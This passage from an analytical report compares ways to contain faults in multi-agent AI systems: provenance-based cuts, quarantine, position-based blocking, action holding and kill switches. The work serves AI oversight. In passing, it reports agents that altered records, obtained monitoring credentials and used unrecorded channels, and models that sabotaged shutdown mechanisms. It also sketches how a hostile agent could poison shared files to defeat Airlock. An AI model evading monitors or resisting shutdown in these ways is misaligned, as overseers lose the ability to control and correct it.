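A simpler version of Airlock, which holds tainted outputs and actions but does not pause any agents, did almost as well. In a wider set of 54 runs, it was clean every time and kept a median of 94 per cent of healthy work. It needed 7 control messages per run, compared with 26.5 for the cut. Most of the benefit seems to come from the provenance record rather than from finding the optimal cut. *PACE* (2026), which calculates a similar cut for agents that use tools, warns that an optimal cut is not necessarily useful. When the model chose an action, cutting off its tainted inputs is rarely both possible and less disruptive than blocking the action itself.

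The cut did clearly better than quarantine when the fault spread heavily. In 10 runs of one workflow, tainted agents also took undeclared actions and started new tasks. Both responses were clean every time, but the cut kept all of the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54 per cent. Stopping the faulty agent's whole team was also clean and kept 54 per cent, so using the record gave quarantine no advantage in these runs.

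This advantage may not carry over to other workflows. In 1,860 simulated pairs of runs with spreading faults, the cut was clean slightly more often than quarantine was, but it kept 0.76 percentage points less work.

Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests with real language models and real lamps. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar that contained a corrupted booking. Every model that read the booking acted on it. Under both quarantine and the cut, the agents sent no wrong lamp commands or room announcements after the alert. When the corrupted booking reached the planning agent, quarantine left all six of a user's questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

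The team recorded its predictions in its own log before each set of tests and reported several that failed. For example, it had expected the cut to need fewer control operations than a simpler method that picks controls one at a time, but the two needed about the same number. No other group appears to have published a test of Airlock.

### An alert that names the wrong place

In the main tests, every alert was correct and identified the output where the fault began. The results therefore don't show how often Airlock would stop healthy agents because of a false alarm, or how well it would work with a monitor that often identifies the wrong agent.

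Zhan and colleagues tested alerts that reported only a symptom, such as an error in a later agent's work. From such an alert, Airlock traces backward through the record and ranks the possible origins. In simulation, it ranked the true origin first in 37 per cent of cases and among the top three in 97 per cent.

In all 36 runs on the test system, the ranking put the symptom first and the true origin second. Tracing forward from the symptom was still enough in 27 runs, because all the later harmful actions depended on that piece of work. It failed in all nine runs of a workflow where the origin also supplied other branches. Tracing forward from several candidates would cover more of those branches but also hold more healthy work.

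Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or its allotted time. An agent can report a false sales figure without exceeding either limit, so another monitor would have to find that error.

### Reading is not the same as using

The record shows what an agent received, which may differ from what influenced it. Zhan and colleagues tried Airlock with three coding agents that were revising a document together. A storage fault gave one reviewer an outdated version three times. As a result, the record marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted, whether or not they relied on the outdated text. An agent that reads a faulty output to correct it also becomes tainted.

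Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, narrow the tainted set by looking for independent support. Their method traces the effects of a faulty memory forward, but keeps a conclusion if at least one source outside the tainted set also supports it. The rule is lenient, because it keeps a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget even if the untainted source supports only the destination.

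Their method repairs an agent's memory after a failure, which Airlock does not do. In 150 test cases it produced a correct new answer 85.3 per cent of the time, against 77.3 per cent when a language model chose what to repair. However, the error later returned in 26.6 per cent of cases, compared with 12.1 per cent for the language model's broader repair. Like Airlock, it has to be given the origin of the fault.

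### Channels outside the record

If engineers forget to measure one of the lines connected to a busbar, the busbar's differential relay calculates a false difference, much as it does when it loses a signal. The relay may trip needlessly, but the mistake is easy to discover.

An unrecorded channel between agents is harder to notice than an unmeasured conductor because it produces no imbalance. If one agent leaves a message where no checkpoint monitors it, the record shows no connection between that agent and the agent that reads it, so the safeguard leaves the second agent running after an alert. The unrecorded channel therefore reduces dependability, whereas an unmeasured conductor mainly reduces security. In the July 2026 incident, agents turned a service for installing software into a message board, so recording only their official messages would not have been enough.

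*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends confining agents to monitored channels, which makes such gaps less likely. Even then, some events may happen outside the system. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who directly edits a document that agents later read. The agents' logs can show which agents read the altered document but not who altered it.

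In the meeting-room tests, Zhan and colleagues found that all 1,870 recorded changes in the lamps matched actions that had passed through a checkpoint. This is good evidence that no agent controlled a lamp directly, but the check could not detect agents exchanging information by another route.

Airlock also assumes that agents do not try to evade it, but the agents in July altered some records and obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. A hostile agent that understood Airlock could put false information in a file that every other agent reads. Nearly all the work would then be tainted, and quarantine would stop almost everything.

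### When the record falls behind

Airlock worked quickly with about ten agents on three computers. Zhan and colleagues then tried 63 agents, divided among 16, 32 or 63 sites on two computers. None of the 22 runs reached a confirmed boundary, and only one, at 16 sites, was clean. At 63 sites, none of the six runs was clean, and the record lagged 52 to 91 seconds behind the agents.

Choosing what to cut still took about half a second, and the checkpoints usually carried out an order within 40 milliseconds. The delay came from the single coordinator, which could not process the journals fast enough. It detected that its record was incomplete and released nothing, but it could not stop harmful actions that happened before the relevant journals arrived. Splitting the coordinator's work among several machines might help, but the team has not tested this.

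If a site loses contact completely, its authority to act expires, and its checkpoint then holds new and pending actions. A broken link therefore stops work. In Chile, by contrast, the line kept running after a failed link had disabled part of its protection.

The simulator had predicted that every run at 32 sites would be clean, but none of the ten was. The simulator assumed that journals arrive instantly, so its other results also warrant caution.

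### Blocking agents by their position

A scheme that doesn't need a live record avoids this delay. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for banks. Each agent declares in advance which other agents it depends on. If an agent fails a test, the scheme blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents.

In their example of 17 agents, the one that manages trades fails, and the scheme blocks six others. Two of these, which monitor position limits and calculate exposure to trading partners, use the failed agent's output directly. The other four, including one that sends alerts about breached limits, depend on those two. The remaining ten agents keep running.

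The number of agents the scheme blocks depends on the layout. The same graph has three other agents at the top level, and a failure in one of them would block only three or four others. If all 17 agents shared one workspace and each depended on the rest, any failure would stop the whole group.

The scheme also doesn't account for timing, so it blocks an agent that last used the trading agent's output a week before the failure. An agent that used the output through an undeclared route keeps running. Airlock would not block the first agent, and would catch the second if the route passed through a checkpoint.

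Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the scheme only in simulation. They forced the trading agent to fail, and the blocking of six other agents followed directly from the rule. A separate monitor, which checks for changes in agents' stated reasoning, then flagged the same seven agents. This does not independently confirm the result, because the simulation had inserted a change into exactly those seven.

Airlock's tests give a better idea of how much healthy work is lost when tasks are blocked by position. One of the alternative responses tested stopped every task that the workflow's plan placed downstream of the fault. It was clean in all 54 runs but kept a median of only 38 per cent of healthy work, and about 25 per cent when the fault spread heavily. That is still better than cancelling everything, and the response needs no record of what each agent has read.

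A fixed boundary can also protect a particular action without stopping the agents. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied a row of four agents where only the last, the Executor, carries out actions. Fixed authorisation rules could contain a compromised agent even when the agents' own judgement failed. The first version often flagged normal behaviour as hijacking, but adding an observer reduced the false-positive rate from 49 to 7 per cent.

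### Checking the content as it passes

All these boundaries need a separate way to identify the faulty output. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines detection with tracing. Its method splits each message into single claims, records which earlier claims each one came from, and checks doubtful claims against a collection of known facts. It then blocks false claims or returns to an earlier version of the work.

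The researchers inserted a false claim and measured how often the agents still produced a usable result that did not contain it. The fastest version of the method succeeded in 88 per cent of runs and the strictest in 93 per cent. Simply asking the agents to reflect on their work succeeded in 32 per cent. The checks made successful runs slower, averaging 150 seconds with the fastest version and 218 with the strictest, compared with 92 for reflection.

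Detection alone helped little. When Xie and colleagues removed the step that blocks or reverses false claims, only 3.1 per cent of runs ended without the false claim, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence.

Zhan and colleagues included a response modelled on this method in their comparison, where it was clean in only 3 of 54 runs. Their version blocked the faulty agent's output only after an alert, by which time other agents had often read it. The original method checks messages during the work, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would perform. The original needs a reliable source of facts to check against, and Xie and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt to its decisions.

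## Which route suits an AI safeguard that can neither wait nor locate exactly?

With a complete record, a safeguard can locate a fault quickly, but many groups of agents have no such record. The safeguard must then wait, halt a few suspects or halt every agent. The best choice depends on how fast the harm builds up, how much disruption halting healthy agents causes, how long the search takes and how many alerts are false.

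### Five responses to one alert

The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor raises an alert about a group of 100 agents. If the fault is real, one agent is causing 10 units of harm per second and will continue until the safeguard halts it. Each halted agent loses 0.05 units of work per second. Investigators need 60 seconds to find the culprit or to establish that the alert was false. Harm and lost work after that don't count unless healthy agents stay halted.

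| Response | Real fault | False alarm | Average if 1 alert in 20 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 60 seconds, then halt the culprit | 600 | 0 | 30 |
| Halt all 100 until a manual restart after 600 seconds | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Halt all 100 and release the healthy ones after 60 seconds | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Halt the likeliest suspect, who is the culprit half the time | 303 | 3 | 18 |
| Halt ten suspects, who include the culprit 95 per cent of the time | 60 | 30 | 31.5 |

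When the safeguard halts ten suspects, the lost work comes to 10 × 0.05 × 60, or 30 units. There is also a 5 per cent chance that the culprit is not among them and causes the full 600 units of harm, which adds another 30 on average.

For a real fault, halting ten suspects is by far the cheapest response. But if only one alert in twenty is real, halting the likeliest suspect costs least, and even waiting is slightly cheaper than halting ten. If p is the share of alerts that are real, the average costs are

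- waiting: 600p
- halting one suspect: 3 + 300p
- halting ten suspects: 30 + 30p

Waiting therefore leads to the smallest loss if fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are real. Halting one suspect leads to the smallest loss if between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 are real, and halting ten does if the share is higher.

Halting every agent never has the lowest average loss here, but it has the lowest worst-case loss if the healthy agents can return after 60 seconds. The loss never exceeds 300 units, whereas halting ten suspects leads to a loss of 630 if the culprit is not among them. An operator that could not survive a loss of 600 might reasonably accept a loss of 300 every time. The benefit disappears if the agents have to wait for a manual restart, which makes the loss from the same trip ten times as large.

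The list of suspects doesn't have to be very accurate. For a real fault, halting ten suspects leads to a smaller expected loss than halting everyone, as long as the ten include the culprit more than 55 per cent of the time. That seems achievable with a good record, judging by the simulations in which Zhan and colleagues traced symptoms back to their origin. However, if other agents have already acted on the culprit's output, the safeguard has to halt them too.

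### Faster spread and slower restarts

Suppose the fault spreads, so that the harm starts at 10 units per second and doubles every 10 seconds. Over 60 seconds it adds up to

10 × (10 / ln 2) × (2⁶ − 1) ≈ 9,090 units

Or suppose the harm stays constant, but halted agents cannot resume for 300 seconds because someone has to check their work first. The table shows both cases, and its averages again assume that one alert in twenty is real.

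| Response | Doubling harm, real fault | Doubling harm, average | Slow restart, real fault | Slow restart, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then halt the culprit | 9,090 | 454 | 600 | 30 |
| Halt all, then release the healthy | 300 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Halt one suspect | 4,550 | 230 | 315 | 30 |
| Halt ten suspects | 484 | 53 | 180 | 152 |

When harm keeps doubling, halting everyone results in the smallest loss if the fault is real. But averaged over real and false alerts, halting ten suspects loses less unless at least about six in ten alerts are real. A fast fault therefore justifies halting everyone only if the alert is fairly reliable, or if a loss of 9,000 units would be disastrous.

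When agents are slow to restart, it is better to halt fewer of them. Waiting causes the same average loss as halting one suspect, while halting ten causes about five times as much.

### When it is better to wait

Deliberate delay works best when harm builds up slowly and people can reverse it. Narayanan and Nagaraj build such a delay into their scheme for banks. Their monitor converts each record of an agent's reasoning into a list of numbers, which it treats as a direction in space. It then compares the average direction of recent records with that of approved ones:

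D = 1 − cos(angle between the two averages)

If D is above a threshold but no more than 1.5 times the threshold, the agent keeps working while a person reviews a sample of its reasoning. If D is higher than that, or the flag lasts more than a set number of days, the scheme quarantines the agent and blocks any agents that depend on it. Like an inverse-time relay, the scheme acts sooner when D is larger.

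Narayanan and Nagaraj argue that a single threshold would have to determine both whether an agent deserves a closer look and whether to take it out of service. They set the lower threshold so that the riskiest agents, when healthy, would exceed it in 5 per cent of monitoring periods. Among 100 such agents, about five would be falsely flagged per period. Quarantining all five would be disruptive, because each would have to pass a full validation before returning.

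The threshold must also suit the amount of data. In one simulation, a threshold set by a common shortcut flagged about 90 per cent of healthy high-risk agents, because the shortcut ignored how much the average of a small recent sample varies by chance. With so many false alarms, it would be hard to keep up with even the human reviews.

But the riskiest agents in their example execute trades and make credit decisions, and either kind could do a lot of damage during a review lasting several days. The delay suits their lower-risk agents better, such as those that look up data or format reports.

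People can also misjudge how much time they have, as OpenAI's responders did when they let the evaluation continue in June 2026. A delay is safer if the safeguard trips by default when the delay ends, as it does under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule.

### When it is better to measure a boundary

If every message and action passes through a recorder, the safeguard may not need to halt a large group of suspects. If a complete record let the safeguard identify the culprit in the example within half a second, a real fault would cause a loss of about 8 units, 5 from harm and 3 from lost work, and a false alarm would cause a loss of 3.

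Recording takes time. In tests with very short tasks, Zhan and colleagues found that passing work between agents took 165 to 836 milliseconds with Airlock, compared with 7 to 50 with Google's A2A protocol. But the agents spent most of their time on the work, so whole workflows took at most 8.5 per cent longer.

Unrecorded channels are a bigger problem. They make such a boundary much better suited to accidental faults, such as a corrupted calendar, than to an incident like the one in July 2026.

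Setting boundaries around groups of agents instead of individual ones may help with both. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert, who advises companies to list all their agents and divide them into small groups whose access they can withdraw separately. If the 100 agents worked in ten separate groups of ten, an operator who knew only which group was affected could halt ten agents instead of 100. The operator would still have to block or monitor every connection between groups, but that is easier than recording everything each agent reads.

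### When it is better to trip widely

A wide trip suits faults that spread fast in systems that can restart quickly and with little loss, as power lines do in fuse saving. To help agents lose less work in a restart, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends saving the state of long tasks at intervals, so that operators can return to the last sound version. The halted agents then lose only the work done after that version was saved.

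Some stops are themselves dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt risky technologies, gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Trained operators have to shut such a plant down in a set order. An agent halfway through moving a company's records might need similar care.

Perez also describes a wide trip caused by a lack of selectivity. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable AI models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked a known way around the models' safeguards.

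Anthropic argued that the order was unnecessary because the weakness was narrow and already known. Whoever was right, users the order did not cover lost access for up to 19 days. That outage is closer to the manual restart in the five-response example than to the quick release. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied by cutting off far fewer users.

The stop command can also be a weakness. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. In other experiments, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. The tests were artificial and don't show how common such behaviour is in practice. Still, both problems are good reasons to authenticate stop commands and to enforce them by withdrawing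 passwords and network connections rather than asking the agent to stop.

### Making the action wait

Besides letting an agent work or halting it, the safeguard can let the agent continue but delay its effects on the outside world. As Perez points out, a language model only produces a request to send an email, and another program sends it. That program can hold payments, messages and device commands as soon as an alert arrives, while investigators look for the source.

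*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could work. It describes a system that sorts actions by whether they can be undone. An agent booking a holiday can reserve a hotel immediately, because the system can cancel the reservation if the flight turns out to be unavailable. The system holds the confirmation email, which can't be unsent, and tells the agent it is queued so the agent can carry on. It sends the email only when the whole booking has succeeded and no earlier work that might conflict with the booking is still pending.

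In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid messages, Atomix released all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. In another test, 30 per cent of the agents' calls to other software failed by design. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and a method that returned to a saved state completed 16, so the two recovered from errors about equally well. But holding also works for actions that returning to a saved state cannot reverse.

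Atomix waits for tasks to finish but doesn't wait for someone to find a fault. Operators can add their own check before it releases anything, which could include whether an alert is still open. *Cordon* (2026) similarly holds the effects of a whole task until the end, when a check can cover everything the agent did and still prevent irreversible effects.

To add this option to the example, suppose that holding an agent's actions is a tenth as disruptive as halting the agent, because the agent can keep preparing work. Suppose also that all the harm comes from actions the safeguard can hold.

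| Response | Real fault | False alarm | Average if 1 alert in 20 is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the actions of all 100 agents for 60 seconds | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Hold the actions of ten suspects for 60 seconds | 33 | 3 | 4.5 |

For a real fault, both do about half as much harm as halting ten suspects. Holding the actions of ten suspects also does the least harm on average, because a false alarm now does so little. This result depends heavily on the assumption that delaying an action does a tenth as much harm as halting an agent. If the two were equally harmful, holding would have no advantage.

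Zhan and colleagues tested a broad and a narrow version of this idea. The broad version blocked every protected action, whichever agent requested it. It prevented all harmful actions after the alert in 54 runs but kept a median of only 65 per cent of healthy work. In the smart-home service, it also stopped an automation program that had never read the corrupted schedule.

The narrow version blocked only the protected actions of agents that the fault had reached. When the fault did not spread further, this version matched Airlock's minimum-cost cut in 839 of 840 simulated runs. When the fault did spread, the narrow version kept 6.2 percentage points less of the healthy work than the cut and was clean 5.3 percentage points less often, because the affected agents kept running and passing the fault to others.

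### When holding fails

Holding is a poor choice for urgent services. If an agent sends emergency alerts or adjusts a medical device, a minute's delay could do more harm than the fault. Operators can exempt such actions, but a faulty agent could then use the exemption too.

Agents can also do harm inside the held area, without sending anything out, by corrupting shared files or reading confidential data, such as the stored secrets in the July 2026 incident. If a tenth of the harm in the example happened inside, holding all the actions would result in a loss of 90 units for a real fault, compared with 60 for halting ten suspects.

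The hold must also cover every route by which an action can leave the system. Atomix depends on every action passing through its controls and on correct labelling of the irreversible ones. If a developer labels a bank transfer as reversible, the system will carry it out immediately. An action may also have left before the alert. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, so stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

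Releasing the actions afterwards also needs care, because an action that was correct when the agent planned it may have become wrong. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) consider an agent about to publish data it has read as approved. Before it publishes, a routine audit note may change the data's version number without affecting the approval, or a failed test may change the number and withdraw the approval. A safeguard that checks only the version number would block publication in both cases, while one that checks whether the data are still approved would block it only in the second.

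People may not be able to review every held action. If each of the 100 agents requests one action per second, 6,000 are waiting after a minute, and one reviewer would need nearly 17 hours to check them at 10 seconds each. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for supervising large markets of AI agents, warns that a highly capable system might overwhelm human reviewers in this way. It is more practical to find the source and then release the actions of the agents it did not affect.

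### Proposals for stopping groups of agents

Several recent proposals would stop agents automatically, but most assume that the safeguard already knows which agent, task or machine to stop.

The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* rely least on knowing where the fault is. They would respond to warning signs across a market, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. The mildest response is to slow down or charge fees to particular agents or parts of the market, and the strongest is to pause all non-essential activity. Normal operation would resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. This is a wide trip with a planned restart, but the analysis has no time limit, so the pause could turn into the expensive manual restart in the example. Someone would also have to decide in advance which activity was essential.

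*DynaTrust* (2026) gives each agent a trust score and isolates any agent whose score falls too low, such as below 0.3. It first starts a replacement with the same role but without the suspect's memory, and isolates the suspect only when the replacement is running. This avoids interrupting the work, but it requires a known suspect and time to spare. In the example, if the replacement took five seconds to start, waiting for it would save 0.25 units of work but let the culprit cause 50 units of harm. For a fast fault, isolating the suspect first would be better.

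*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes, as future work, a quarantine for several agents at once. It would start when a filter between agents detected a pattern of violations across several pairs of agents, and it would freeze the contaminated part of the task plan while the rest continued. Waiting for a pattern reduces false alarms but gives the fault time to spread, and the quarantine can freeze the right part only if the plan is accurate.

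Commercial products concentrate on stopping single agents. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) reports JetStream's claim that its switch can withdraw one agent's access without affecting others. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch targets rogue AI agents* describes a similar product that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing in time which one to stop. Both products could quickly trip ten suspect agents, but something else would have to choose which ten.

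At the largest scale, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutting down a whole data centre that is running a dangerous system. Even for a trip this wide, the authorities must first locate the hardware, for example by tracing the system's internet address. A system with copies in several data centres could keep running if only one were shut down.

*Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) still lists system-wide interrupts as an open research problem. Such an interrupt would override individual agents and could return the whole system to an earlier state.

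Lawmakers have mostly focused on whether AI systems can be stopped. Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that a switch triggered too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm.

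Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements for stopping AI in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. In incidents involving agents, people usually lacked the technical ability to stop the system rather than the legal authority. Reported incidents are not a random sample, and language models can misclassify them, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

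Operators can test whether they are able to stop their agents before an emergency occurs. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they are inactive and can no longer reach any system. It advises testing agents together, because testing them one at a time can miss what a team can do. The drill could also include a restart, to show whether healthy agents can return in 60 seconds or need 600.
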